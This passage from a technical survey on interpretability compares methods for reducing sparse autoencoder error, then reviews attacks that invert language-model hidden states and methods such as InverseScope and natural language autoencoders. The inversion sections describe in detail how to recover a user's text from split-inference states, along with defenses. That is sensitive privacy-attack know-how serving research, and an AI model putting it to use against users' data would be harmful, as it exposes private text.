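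*Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that squared reconstruction error does not directly measure whether a quantity can still be predicted from the reconstruction. A reconstruction equal to half of x has a large error, but doubling it recovers x. An SAE that drops one small coordinate may have an error of only 4%, but the information in that coordinate may be unrecoverable.

Engels and colleagues report one regression that someone with only the code could apply. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, a linear map of SAE(x) explained about 50% of the variance in the nonlinear error. They warn that this may be misleading, because the definition of the nonlinear error involves SAE(x). A short derivation supports the warning. Write N for the nonlinear error, so that, apart from a constant, x = SAE(x) + Bx + N. Least squares makes N uncorrelated with x and therefore with Bx, so in each coordinate

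Cov(N, SAE(x)) = −Var(N)

The reconstruction therefore always predicts some of the nonlinear error. But if the decoder already returns the average activation for every code, the total error is uncorrelated with SAE(x), so the reconstruction's predictions of the linear and nonlinear errors must cancel. Predicting one part of the error well may therefore not make the activation any easier to recover.

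### Search for a better code

Some of the error comes from the encoder, which chooses the latents in a single pass and may choose badly. Gradient pursuit keeps the dictionary fixed and searches for a better code for each activation. It adds the latent whose direction best matches the current error, adjusts the values of all the latents chosen so far, and repeats until it reaches the allowed number of latents.

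The earlier toy dictionary shows how pursuit can help. With x = (3, 4, 1) and two latents allowed, the toy encoder keeps the two largest dot products, 5 for (0.6, 0.8, 0) and 4 for (0, 1, 0). The decoder then returns (3, 8, 0), which is further from x than the (3, 4, 0) it would return with one latent. Pursuit also starts with (0.6, 0.8, 0), but then picks the direction that removes the remaining error, (0, 0, 1). A trained encoder would learn to avoid such a crude mistake, which limits how much pursuit can gain in practice.

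Engels and colleagues ran gradient pursuit with Gemma Scope dictionaries at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, using as many latents for each activation as the original encoder had. The total FVU fell by 3 to 5%, and the nonlinear FVU barely changed. They suspect that pursuit mainly corrects easy linear errors, such as reconstructions whose norm is too small.

This result does not fit well with their proposal that the nonlinear error consists mostly of the SAE's mistakes. If the encoder made most of those mistakes, a better encoder should have reduced them. The mistakes may instead come from the dictionary's directions, which pursuit does not change, or the nonlinear error may contain more of the dense component than they supposed.

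*Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*, a related method, uses pursuit to build the dictionary as well. It adds an activation to the dictionary whenever the existing entries reconstruct it too poorly. This takes about 1% of the time needed to train an SAE, with some loss of performance.

### Use the SAEs of earlier components

Because the residual stream is a running sum, SAEs for the preceding stream and the attention and feed-forward blocks may capture something the layer 20 SAE misses. Engels and colleagues fitted linear maps to predict the layer 20 error from the reconstructions of these earlier components. The reconstructions explained 6 to 10% of the total error and 4 to 14% of the nonlinear error.

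The gain is modest, but this method doesn't need x at layer 20, so a researcher who has saved the codes of several components could apply it without rerunning the model. It also helps with tracing circuits, the chains of features through which a model computes something, where the SAE error otherwise appears as a large unexplained term. However, each additional SAE adds its own active latents, about 60 per token in this experiment, and a fair comparison has to include them.

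### Train another SAE on the error

If the error contains features that the first SAE missed, a second SAE can try to learn them. *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025) does this for text from a particular field. It freezes a pretrained SAE and trains another to predict its error e on that text:

ê = D₂ σ(W₂x + b₂)

The second SAE takes the full activation x as input and is trained to predict the original SAE's error. Adding its prediction ê to the original SAE's output gives the completed reconstruction, SAE(x) + ê. The original SAE stays frozen, so its latents keep their meanings. Retraining it on the new text could degrade them.

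Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, repeat the step several times. Their first SAE reconstructs x, the second takes the first one's error as input and reconstructs that, and each later SAE works on whatever its predecessors have left:

r₁ = x

r₂ = x − SAE₁(r₁)

r₃ = x − SAE₁(r₁) − SAE₂(r₂)

The final reconstruction is the sum of all the outputs. This is boosting, a method that machine learning researchers have long used for prediction.

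The paper compares eight boosted SAEs with one expanded SAE that has as many latents as the eight together, and reports that their sparsity is comparable. All the SAEs trained on 800 million tokens.

| Language model | Variance explained, expanded SAE | Variance explained, eight boosted SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| GELU-1L | 0.946 | 0.961 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.987 | 0.998 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 0.948 | 0.995 |

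On Gemma, boosting left about a tenth as much squared error as the expanded SAE. Its features were also more similar across training runs, with an average best-match cosine of 0.58, compared with 0.27 for the expanded SAE. Boosting had higher interpretability scores on GELU-1L and about the same scores on the other two models.

These scores don't convert directly into the FVU used so far. Gadgil and colleagues compute the variance explained for each coordinate and then average the results, so a coordinate that hardly varies counts as much as one that varies a lot.

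The total L0 also grows, because every SAE in the sequence adds its own active latents. The researchers argue that this doesn't make individual latents harder to interpret, and their scores support this, but anyone trying to understand a particular activation has more latents to read. Latents from later SAEs also tend to be narrower. On Pythia-160M, for example, one latent from the first SAE responds to programming concepts in general, while one from the last responds to specific terms such as "syntax error" and "Java". Using only the best single latent, boosting detected the language of European Parliament documents slightly less accurately than the expanded SAE (92.0% compared with 94.2%). And because each SAE needs the errors of the previous ones, the SAEs can't be trained in parallel.

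Engels and colleagues found that the seemingly irreducible nonlinear error is roughly constant at a fixed L0. When L0 can rise, as in boosting, further SAEs can remove much of the total error, including, it seems, a good part of what the linear map could not predict. We don't yet know whether a short code can capture the nonlinear error.

### Train on a narrower range of text

A domain-specific SAE uses all its latents for one kind of text. *Resurrecting the Salmon* trained JumpReLU SAEs at layer 20 of Gemma 2 on about 195,000 clinical questions and answers (roughly 50 million tokens). These SAEs explained more variance than Gemma Scope and had more specialized latents, including one for infectious mononucleosis. Some of the Gemma Scope latents that the paper lists from the same field respond to the word "often" or to the articles "a" and "an".

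They then repeated the regressions of Engels and colleagues on the 9B model. The activation predicted both the length and the direction of the clinical SAEs' errors less well than it did for Gemma Scope's. They conclude that the clinical SAEs had learned linear features that Gemma Scope missed, so the remaining error is smaller and more purely nonlinear.

The first half of that conclusion follows from the results, but the second is doubtful, because the paper also reports a higher nonlinear FVU for the clinical SAEs. Nonlinear FVU measures nonlinear error as a fraction of the activation's variance, so it would not have risen if the nonlinear error had merely become a larger share of a smaller total error. By this measure, specializing seems to have removed linear error and added some nonlinear error.

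The training text was also very uniform. About 183,000 of the examples came from a single collection of medical entrance exam questions, and the researchers put everything into one format. Real clinical notes are messier, so the gain might be smaller on them.

### Take out the dominant direction

In some models, the SAE wastes latents on a single direction that one number could capture. Delisle and Tan found this dominant direction in the middle layers and call it the first principal component, or PC1.

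An SAE can reconstruct PC1 in infinitely many ways. Suppose x has a component of length 100 along PC1. One latent whose direction is PC1 could supply it. So could two latents with directions 60 degrees to either side of PC1, each with a value of 100. Each contributes 50 along PC1 and about 87 sideways, and the sideways parts cancel. The TopK rule allows either solution as long as the total number of active latents stays within k.

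Different training runs therefore build PC1 from different sets of latents. These latents also look extremely important when researchers remove one at a time and measure how much the loss rises. In the example, removing one of the pair leaves a sideways component of 87 that was never in the activation. In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 randomly chosen latents. Two latents counted as a match if the cosine between their directions was at least 0.7.

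The bypass removes PC1 before training. Let v be the unit vector along PC1 and μ the mean activation:

p = v · (x − μ)

SAE input = x − μ − pv

final reconstruction = μ + SAE output + pv

The SAE never sees PC1, and the exact value p goes straight to the final reconstruction. In the affected models, the share of the 50 most important latents with a match in another run rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The whole dictionary's reproducibility changed much less, staying between 44% and 68%.

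With 64 active latents, the bypass also reduced the error outside PC1, by 33.9% on Qwen-2.5-7B but by only 0.8 to 4.9% on the other models. The added loss fell by 44% on Qwen, from 0.115 to 0.065 nats, and by 8% on GPT-2.

These comparisons give the bypass an advantage because it uses 64 latents plus p, a total of 65 numbers. Delisle and Tan therefore repeated the training with 63 latents plus p.

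| Language model | Unexplained variance outside PC1, 64 latents | 63 latents + p | 64 latents + p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.141 | 0.138 | 0.137 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.226 | 0.224 | 0.223 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.208 | 0.207 | 0.206 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.323 | 0.202 | 0.201 |

At an equal budget, the bypass loses between a fifth and a third of its gain on the first three models and almost none on Qwen, but it still does better than the standard SAE on every model. The improvement is large only on Qwen, probably because the standard SAE there uses about 27 of its 64 active latents for PC1-aligned directions even on ordinary tokens, compared with about 3 on GPT-2.

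Researchers who mainly want reproducible latents can take the simpler approach of adding a small penalty on the size of the latents. This penalizes the two-latent solution in the example more, because its values sum to 200 instead of 100. On GPT-2, such a penalty raised the reproducibility of the top 50 from 6.4% to 94.9%, while L0 and the error outside PC1 each changed by less than 1%.

The problem with PC1 probably has little effect on the linear and nonlinear error that Engels and colleagues measured. Delisle and Tan found that in the released Gemma Scope and Llama Scope SAEs, the FVU outside PC1 was typically only 2 to 5% higher than the total FVU. For the newer Gemma Scope 2 it was about twice the total, so anyone repeating the regressions on those SAEs should report both figures.

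### Baselines for a generative method

A generative model of activations is more complicated than the methods described so far, so it should beat those simpler methods before anyone credits it with recovering something they can't.

A larger SAE is the obvious alternative. On GPT-2, Delisle and Tan found that doubling the dictionary cut the unexplained variance outside PC1 from 0.149 to 0.131, and doubling the number of active latents cut it to 0.113. In the same experiment, the bypass cut it only to 0.144. A generative model with hundreds of millions of parameters should be compared with both the SAE it is meant to improve and an SAE trained with a comparable amount of compute.

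A second SAE trained on the error is a stronger baseline, since this method, called boosting, beat an expanded SAE on all three models that Gadgil and colleagues tested. The comparison should match total L0. If the two SAEs each have an L0 of 60, it should also include a single SAE with an L0 of 120.

The dense linear side channel is the cheapest of these baselines to fit. Engels and colleagues suggest the idea, without testing it, as an addition to the SAE architecture. Alongside the code, it stores r numbers that a linear map computes from x, and a second linear map turns them into a correction:

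x̂ = SAE(x) + QPx

P has r rows, Q has r columns, and a constant may be added. For a pretrained SAE, a researcher can take the fitted matrix B and keep only the r directions in which Bx varies most, which gives the smallest squared error of any channel of that size. The size r has to be small, because a channel with r equal to the dimension of x could pass x through unchanged and make the SAE unnecessary. The bypass resembles a channel with r = 1, except that the SAE trains with PC1 already removed.

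Dense numbers are a poor substitute for latents in general. Delisle and Tan compared their SAEs with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions of greatest variance. When PCA used 64 numbers to describe the variance outside PC1, it left 34 to 74% of that variance unexplained, depending on the model, while standard SAEs with 64 latents left 12 to 32%. Part of the SAEs' advantage is that they also encode information in which latents are active, which the count of 64 leaves out. Choosing 64 out of 14,336 latents can convey up to about 590 bits in addition to their values.

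All of these methods use x, so they are fair baselines only for a generative method that also uses x. A method that uses only the code z should be compared with baselines that also use only z. The simplest is to refit the decoder by least squares on stored pairs of codes and activations. A small neural network trained to predict x from z would be a stronger baseline, because with enough data it approaches E[x|z], the prediction from z with the lowest expected squared error. Neither requires a generative model, and both should be quick to train once the activations have been collected.

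## Recover the input tokens from hidden states

Most work on inverting activations comes from privacy research, which usually calls them hidden states. In split inference, for example, a user's device runs the first few layers of a model and sends the resulting states to a server, which runs the rest. Anyone who can invert the states can read the user's text.

### Match embeddings to the vocabulary

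Inversion is easiest before the first layer, where each position holds only its token's embedding. (GPT-2 also adds a position vector, which the researcher can subtract.) An open model's embedding table is public, so the researcher can compare the hidden state with every row and choose the closest. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) describes this nearest-neighbor search as one of the most widely used attacks on split inference. The search is very reliable because token embeddings tend to be nearly at right angles to one another.

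Another approach uses the pseudo-inverse of the embedding table E, the nearest equivalent of an inverse for a matrix that isn't square. If u is a list with a 1 at the right token and 0 everywhere else, the embedding is uE, and multiplying it by the pseudo-inverse gives an estimate of u. The estimate can't be exact, because 768 numbers cannot hold 50,257 independent entries. In a table of that size, the estimate's entry for the right token averages 768/50,257, or about 0.015, instead of 1.

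Searching for the token by distance is safer than using cosine similarity or the pseudo-inverse. Suppose three tokens have the embeddings (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 0), and the observed vector is (1, 0). A search by distance finds the first token, which is at distance 0. Cosine similarity can't distinguish the first token from the third, because their embeddings point the same way. The pseudo-inverse gives the three tokens scores of 0.2, 0 and 0.4, so it selects the third token instead of the first.

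*Privacy from Symmetry* proposes a defense in which the server sees the states only after an unknown rotation, so it can't compare them with the public table. But a rotation leaves the distances between vectors unchanged, and the paper doesn't rule out attacks that first work out how the rotated vectors line up with the originals.

After the first layer, a token's state depends on its context, so no fixed table lists the possible states. The logit lens multiplies a middle-layer state by the model's final matrix, as if the state came from the last layer, but this gives scores for the next token and doesn't recover the input. At the end of "The capital of France is", the logit lens might return "Paris", whereas inversion should return "is" and the words before it. The two methods are easy to confuse in GPT-2, which uses the same table for its embeddings and its final matrix, but a high logit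 lens score for a word is no evidence that the word was in the prompt.

### What the injectivity theorem proves

Later states still contain enough information to identify the prompt, at least in theory. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues prove this in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, which they released in October 2025 and published at the ICLR conference in 2026. Their theorem concerns decoder-only transformers, where each position depends only on itself and earlier positions. It compares states at the last position, the only one that depends on the whole prompt. It makes these assumptions:

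- The vocabulary and the maximum prompt length are finite.
- Every component is real-analytic, meaning that near any point it equals a convergent power series. Softmax and the GELU activation function qualify, but ReLU doesn't.
- The initial weights come from a continuous distribution, such as a Gaussian.
- Training takes a finite number of gradient descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1.

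Under these assumptions, with probability one, no two different prompts have the same state at the last position.

The proof starts with two prompts and treats the squared distance between their states as a function of the model's weights. This function is analytic, and an analytic function that isn't zero everywhere can be zero only on a set with no volume, such as a curve in a plane. So the proof only needs to find one setting of the weights that separates the two prompts. If the last tokens differ, the embeddings alone can separate them. If the difference comes earlier, an attention head can copy information from the first differing token to the last position. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, so the weight settings that give any pair the same state still have no volume in total.

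For example, suppose a model had a single weight w, and two prompts gave the states w² and 3w − 2. These are equal only if w is 1 or 2, and a weight drawn from a continuous distribution has zero probability of being either. "Almost surely" refers to this random choice of weights, so with probability 1, every prompt has a unique state. This remains true after training, because the researchers prove that gradient descent can't shrink a region of weights to a set with no volume, such as the points 1 and 2.

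The example also shows that two states can differ, as the theorem requires, and still be close together. If w is 1.001, the states are 1.002001 and 1.003, which differ by only about 0.001.

### Objections to the claim

Many prompts lead to the same answer, such as "yes", but they can still produce different hidden states and slightly different output probabilities. Identical answers therefore don't disprove the paper, although according to a blog post about it, thousands of people on X posted ChatGPT screenshots that supposedly did.

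Another objection is that components such as layer normalization aren't invertible. Nikolaou and colleagues agree, but their theorem covers only the vectors that token sequences can produce, a tiny subset of all vectors. The theorem also requires analytic components, and in an appendix they check the activation functions of modern language models and find that all of them are analytic. ReLU isn't analytic, so the theorem doesn't cover models that use it, but the states of those models don't necessarily collide.

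Finite precision is a more serious limitation, because the theorem assumes exact real numbers and computers store only a limited number of digits. If GPT-2 small stores its last state as 768 numbers of 16 bits each, there are at most 2^12,288 possible states. But there are about 2^15,992 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the longest input the model accepts, so some of them must share a state. Nearly all of these sequences are gibberish, and ordinary texts may never share a state, but the theorem doesn't rule it out.

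The training assumptions are also idealized. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the result to each layer separately and to smooth optimizers such as Adam. Von Strauss notes that the proof still does not cover gradient clipping or low-precision updates, both of which are common in practice.

### How far apart the states are

To look for collisions in trained models, Nikolaou and colleagues took 100,000 prompts from web pages, Wikipedia, code and other text. They compared every pair, about 5 billion in all, and found none closer than their collision threshold of 10⁻⁶. These were the smallest distances for four of the models:

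| Layer | TinyStories-33M | Phi-4-mini-instruct | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.029 | 0.014 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Middle | 1.434 | 1.336 | 0.187 | 0.129 |
| Last | 2.793 | 9.020 | 1.274 | 0.620 |

The threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and unrelated texts are unlikely to have nearly identical states anyway. In a second test, which is more relevant to inversion, the researchers took the 10 prompts with the closest states, added every possible next token to each, and compared the resulting states. For Gemma 3 1B, they again found no collisions among about 34 billion pairs per prompt.

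Von Strauss tested the effect of storing the states less precisely. He ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct normally on texts from film reviews and web pages, then rounded the last-position states. At 8 bits per number, all the states remained distinct. At 4 bits, 1,713 pairs became identical, mostly in the deeper layers. He used one rounding scale per layer, set by the layer's largest value, so a few extreme values could make the steps too coarse for the rest. A better choice of scale might avoid many of these collisions.

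Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in models with 4-bit weights. This is consistent with von Strauss's result because rounding the weights produces a slightly different model that still computes precise states, while rounding the states themselves can merge two that are close together. Nikolaou and colleagues also claim that rounding the weights more than doubles the smallest distance between states, but in their own 4-bit results, it did so for only one of three models. For the other two, the distance grew by factors of about 1.5 and 1.8.

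Von Strauss also reports that the distance between two prompts' hidden states, divided by the number of tokens that differ, shrinks as prompts get longer, and suggests that long prompts are harder to separate. But he measured this on random pairs of texts, which differ at almost every position. Doubling the prompt length roughly doubles the number of differing tokens, so the ratio would fall even if the distances stayed the same. The smallest distances, relative to the norm of the states, were fairly stable across prompt lengths.

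Being able to recover a word from a hidden state doesn't show that the model still uses it. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that a probe never fails because the information is missing from the state, which is true of exact states. But a difference of 0.001 between two states may be too small for a probe to detect or for later layers to use, and Heimersheim and Mendel found that small changes to an activation hardly affect GPT-2's output.

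### SipIt: test one token at a time

Even if every prompt has a unique state, trying all possible prompts is hopeless. A 10-token prompt with GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257¹⁰, or about 10⁴⁷, possibilities. Nikolaou and colleagues avoid this with an algorithm called SipIt, which requires the states at every position in one layer. Because the state at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point, SipIt can recover them in order:

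1. Choose a candidate for the first token, run the model on it up to the observed layer, and compare the result with the stored first state.
2. If the two match within a small tolerance, keep the token. Otherwise, try another candidate.
3. Add a candidate second token to the recovered first token, run the model on both, and compare the result with the stored second state.
4. Continue in this way to the last position.

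Suppose the vocabulary is a, b and c, and the prompt is "c b". SipIt might try a, b and c at the first position, and only c would match. It would then try "c a" and "c b", and the second would match. That takes five tests, and the maximum for two tokens is six.

Recovering a prompt of T tokens takes at most T times the vocabulary size in tests. For 10 tokens and GPT-2's vocabulary, the maximum is 10 × 50,257 = 502,570 tests. Choosing candidates at random would take about half that on average. The paper calls this linear time because the number of tests grows linearly with T, but each test takes more computation later in a long prompt, since attention covers more earlier positions.

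SipIt cuts the number of tests by using gradients to choose candidates. It treats the unknown embedding as a vector that can take any value, adjusts it to bring the model's hidden state closer to the stored one, and tests the untried token whose embedding is nearest. The guarantee holds even if these guesses are poor, because in the worst case SipIt tests the whole vocabulary.

The researchers tested SipIt on GPT-2 Small with 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, 90 of which were meaningful sentences and 10 random tokens. It recovered every token, in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Trying candidates in random order also recovered everything but took about 3,890 seconds. HardPrompts, an older gradient method, recovered none, though its designers built it to find prompts with a similar effect rather than the exact original. SipIt's running time rose only slightly for states from deeper layers.

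A second test used 50 prompts of 10 tokens on versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with 4-bit weights. SipIt again recovered every token. On average, it tried about 60 candidates per position (0.19% of the vocabulary) and took 112 seconds on Mistral, compared with about 270 candidates (0.21%) and 549 seconds on Llama. Nikolaou and colleagues present this as evidence that SipIt tolerates noise. But if they computed the candidate states with the same 4-bit weights as the stored ones, the right token would match exactly, and the test would show only that SipIt works on models with 4-bit weights.

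### Optimize an embedding and choose the token at the end

SipIt tests a real token at every step of its search. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, postpone that choice. They also recover the prompt one position at a time, using GPT-2 small and the states from its last layer. At position t, they start with some vector e and adjust it to reduce

loss = mean squared difference between f(e | recovered tokens) and hₜ

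Here hₜ is the stored state, and f gives the state that the model computes when e follows the tokens already recovered. The optimization stops when the loss falls below 10⁻⁴ or it reaches the step limit. The method looks up the tokens nearest to e only after the optimization stops, then runs the model on them in order of distance. It keeps the first token whose state matches hₜ, or the nearest token if none does.

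All the results below are for prompts of 10 tokens. C4 is a large collection of web text.

| Text | Step limit | Tokens checked at most | Prompts recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 600 | 100 | 10% |
| C4 | 600 | 100 | 35% |
| C4 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 66.9% |
| C4 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 97.5% |

Token accuracy is higher than prompt accuracy because a single wrong token makes the whole prompt count as wrong. If every token had the same independent chance of being correct, recovering 66.9% of prompts would imply a token accuracy of about 96%.

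Słowikowski and Majewski credit the improvement from 66.9% to 97.5% to checking more tokens, but that setting also doubles the step limit. In a separate experiment with the number of tokens kept at 2,000, raising the limit to 2,000 steps brought exact recovery to about 84%, so roughly half of the gain seems to come from the extra steps. Checking 10,000 tokens also means trying up to a fifth of the vocabulary, so the method approaches a brute-force search at difficult positions.

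SipIt recovered all 100 of the same prompts at 0.65 seconds per token, while the most accurate version of the new method recovered 96% at 30.6 seconds per token.

The slower method is useful mainly because it shows how the search behaves. The researchers tracked the true token's rank, which is the number of vocabulary entries closer to e than the true token. The true token was usually at or near the top before step 300 when the method eventually chose correctly, but its median rank never came close to the top, even after 2,000 steps, when the method chose wrongly. The loss fell fastest at the first position and more slowly at each later one.

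A low loss during the search doesn't guarantee the right token, because e can reproduce the stored state without being any token's embedding. The loss from running the model on the chosen token is much more reliable. The running sum of this loss stayed around 10⁻¹¹ for prompts recovered without error. For the other prompts, it jumped at the first wrong token and ended about ten orders of magnitude higher. Anyone with the model can therefore detect a failed inversion without knowing the original text, if the stored states are precise.

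Słowikowski and Majewski also examined 542 wrong tokens from about 450 prompts. Of these, 417 began with a space, as most English words do in GPT-2's vocabulary. The most frequent were common words and punctuation, such as "the", "and" and commas. They suggest that common words are harder to tell apart because their embeddings are close together, and that names or random passwords may be easier to recover.

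The counts are weak evidence for this. Common words would top a list of errors even if every token were equally hard to recover, so the comparison needs error rates. Many of the errors were probably also caused by earlier errors in the same prompt, because after the first error the method tries to match later states with the wrong prefix. About 150 prompts failed, averaging between three and four errors each.

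### The access each method needs

The methods differ in what the researcher must have.

| Method | Weights | States | Other data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest embedding | Embedding table | One position, before the first layer | None |
| SipIt | All layers up to the observed one | Every position | None |
| Method of Słowikowski and Majewski | Whole model | Every position, last layer | None |
| Trained decoder | None | One position at a time | Matching pairs of states and tokens |

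The weights can come from the model's public release, but they must match the model that produced the hidden states. Fine-tuning changes these states, so someone with only the original weights would compare them against the wrong candidates.

A trained decoder learns from examples, so it doesn't need the model's weights. In *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026), a small network recovered about 59% of tokens from states taken after two layers. It was trained on only about 1,100 examples, and the results varied by about 10 percentage points between runs. According to the paper, more examples should improve accuracy. Larger decoders can write out a whole text from a state, but the result is a likely text that may not match the input exactly.

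Another variation optimizes the embeddings of the whole prompt at once. *What Does the Server See?* (2026) reports that this is very effective, and cites the injectivity theorem to argue that if the states match perfectly, the inputs should too. But the theorem covers only sequences of real tokens. The search allows any vectors as inputs, and the theorem doesn't rule out two different sets of vectors producing the same states. The researcher still has to convert the result into tokens and run the model on them to check that the states match.

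### Noise and missing positions

Noise makes inversion fail when it moves a stored state too close to the state of a wrong token. Let Δ be the smallest distance between the states of any two candidate tokens at a given position. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that SipIt recovers every token if the error in each stored state is smaller than Δ/2. For example, if two candidates' states are 10 apart, an error of 4 leaves the stored state at least 6 from the wrong candidate's state, but an error of 6 could put it closer to that state than to the correct one.

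This is a worst-case condition. A random error in 768 dimensions typically has about 1/28 of its length along any particular direction, so it is unlikely to point toward another candidate. A search that compares every token and chooses the closest can therefore often tolerate random errors several times longer than Δ/2. SipIt is faster because it stops at the first match, but a tolerance wide enough for such errors might also accept a wrong token. The error in an SAE reconstruction is not random, so neither the worst-case condition nor the random-error estimate shows that the text can be recovered from the reconstruction.

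*LLM-Attack Suite* (2026) gives some idea of how noise and compression affect approximate attacks. Without a defense, one attack recovered at least 76% of the tokens in passages of code, Wikipedia text and dialogue. Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 15 lowered this to between 10% and 55%. Compression was often a weaker defense. When each 768-number state was shrunk to between 64 and 256 numbers, the suite still recovered about 19% to 69% of tokens. Recovery also varied with the type of text. From GPT-2's states after six layers, that first attack recovered every token of clinical notes written from templates, but only 65% of code and 63% of Wikipedia text.

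The theorem guarantees that the last state alone identifies the prompt, but SipIt can't recover the prompt from it, because SipIt starts at the first token and needs that token's state. Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for this case to future work. Attackers may try to recover only the prompt's meaning, as in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026), where a trained model tries to do so from one state.

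Missing states at the start cause a similar problem. If only the states at positions 6 to 10 were stored, the state at position 6 depends on six unknown tokens, which have about 1.6 × 10²⁸ possible combinations instead of 50,257. If the first five tokens are a standard instruction the researcher already knows, the search at position 6 is no harder than usual. If the researcher guessed those five tokens wrong, usually no token at position 6 would match the stored state.

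## Generate text that accounts for an activation

Recovering the exact prompt that produced an activation returns every word, including words that barely affect the activation. To find out what the activation mainly encodes, a researcher can generate many other texts that produce similar activations and look for what they share. If the texts all describe a doctor but name different people, the activation probably encodes the profession more strongly than the name.

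According to the injectivity theorem, these texts almost surely have different activations, but the differences can be small. What counts as encoded therefore depends on how much difference the researcher allows. When this tolerance is close to zero, only the original prompt qualifies, so everything in it appears to be encoded. Raising the tolerance lets more texts qualify, until any text does and nothing appears to be encoded.

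*InversionView* (2024) applied this idea to language models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. A trained decoder generated the texts, but a person had to read them and work out what they had in common, which was slow when there were many activations.

### InverseScope

Luo, Zhou and Dong (2025), in *InverseScope*, extended the method to models of up to 7 billion parameters and added a way to score hypotheses about what the texts share. Let x₀ be the activation to interpret and x(s) the activation that a text s produces. They want to draw texts with probability

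P(s) ∝ k( distance(x(s), x₀) / ε )

Here ε is the tolerance, and k is a function that decreases with distance. It can fall off smoothly, like a bell curve, or drop to zero at a cutoff. The experiments use cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity.

The formula treats all texts at the same distance alike, however odd they are. In practice, the generator learns from a collection of texts for a single task, such as sentences built from a few templates. This collection acts as a prior, so the generator also favors texts that are common in it.

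Almost no random text has an activation close to x₀, so Luo and colleagues train a generator to write suitable texts directly. It is a copy of GPT-2 small with extra "control layers" that give it access to x₀. If h is the generator's own hidden state at some position, a control layer computes

a = Qh + a₀

b = Kx₀ + b₀

v = Vx₀ + v₀

new h = h + tanh(a · b) v

This resembles attention, but ordinary attention weights sum to 1, so a layer attending only to x₀ would always give it a weight of 1. The tanh allows any weight between −1 and 1, so the generator can give x₀ a large weight when choosing a name and a weight near zero when grammar already determines the next word. A separate linear map for each part of the target model converts that part's activations to a common format, so one generator works for all of them.

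The researchers first fine-tune GPT-2 small on the task's texts, then freeze it and train only the added layers to reproduce each text from its activation plus random noise. Without the noise, the generator tends to memorize which text belongs to which activation. With the noise, an activation could have come from any of several texts, so the generator does best by giving each text its probability given the noisy activation.

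To score a hypothesis, a researcher writes it as a function f that assigns each text a label, such as the name of the person who receives a gift. The feature consistency rate is the probability that a generated text has the same label as the original:

FCR(f) = average of [1 if f(s) = f(s₀), otherwise 0]

The average runs over many original texts s₀ and the texts s generated from their activations. An FCR of 0.9 means that 90% of the generated texts keep the label. The number of labels affects what counts as a high score. With six equally common labels, a generator that did not use x₀ would score about 0.17.

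The first experiment used sentences such as "After John and Mary went to the store, Mary give a drink to", where the next word should be "John". Earlier research had identified which attention heads GPT-2 small uses for this task, which provided known results to check the new method against. For one head in layer 9, all ten generated texts listed in the paper keep John as the recipient and change almost everything else, as in "After John and Steven went to the garden, Steven gave a kiss to". For a head in layer 7, all ten keep Mary as the giver. The earlier research had identified all five of the heads with the highest FCR for the recipient, out of 144, as moving or suppressing that name.

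The generator was also more efficient than *InversionView*'s. On average, 3.5% of its texts fell outside the cutoff, compared with 10.2% for *InversionView*'s. For the worst head, the share was 31.7%, compared with 60.5%.

A second experiment compared InverseScope with SAEs on Gemma-2-2B. It used prompts from RAVEL, a dataset about attributes of things, such as the language people speak in a city. The task was to identify which attribute a prompt was about from the last activation. InverseScope was more accurate at every layer tested than either Gemma Scope's SAEs or smaller ones trained on the same prompts. Luo and colleagues conclude that InverseScope can recover information that SAEs fail to capture.

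This experiment doesn't support such a strong conclusion. For each SAE, it used a single latent to identify an attribute, while InverseScope used the whole activation and a generator trained on the task. Several latents together might have identified the attribute just as well. A fairer test would run InverseScope on both x and SAE(x). If the texts generated from x kept the attribute and those generated from SAE(x) didn't, the attribute would probably be in the SAE error.

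The third experiment explains an earlier finding about translation. Suppose one prompt gives examples of English words with their French translations and ends with "lead", while another contains only "black". If the last activation of the first prompt is copied into the second at certain middle layers, the model outputs "noir", the French for "black", but at later layers it outputs "plomb", the French for "lead". Luo and colleagues found that in Gemma-2-2B, the attention outputs begin to encode the task at about layer 13 but the word to translate only at about layer 16. Between those layers, the activation encodes the task but not the word, so the model translates whatever word is in the second prompt. LLaMA-2-7B showed the same pattern.

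InverseScope works reliably only on texts of a few dozen tokens, and people still have to come up with the hypotheses. It also assumes that the model treats texts with similar activations as interchangeable, on the grounds that the later layers are continuous functions. Continuity guarantees this only for small enough differences, and how small depends on the layer and the direction. The plateaus that Heimersheim and Mendel found in GPT-2 give the assumption some support, but SAE errors do more harm than isotropic noise of the same size, so the distance between two activations doesn't reliably show whether the model treats them alike.

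### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) writes a description of the activation instead of another input that would produce it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed it at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. An NLA has two parts, both of which start as copies of the language model under study:

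- The activation verbalizer (AV) receives a fixed prompt in which the activation x replaces the embedding of one special token, and writes a description s of up to about 500 tokens.
- The activation reconstructor (AR) reads only the description and turns it back into a vector. It consists of the model's layers up to the one that x came from, followed by a learned linear map and a constant.

The training loss is the average squared error of this round trip:

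loss = E‖x − AR(s)‖², where s is a random description from AV(x)

The researchers first scale every activation to length 1. For the Claude models, most activations come from a layer two-thirds of the way through the model.

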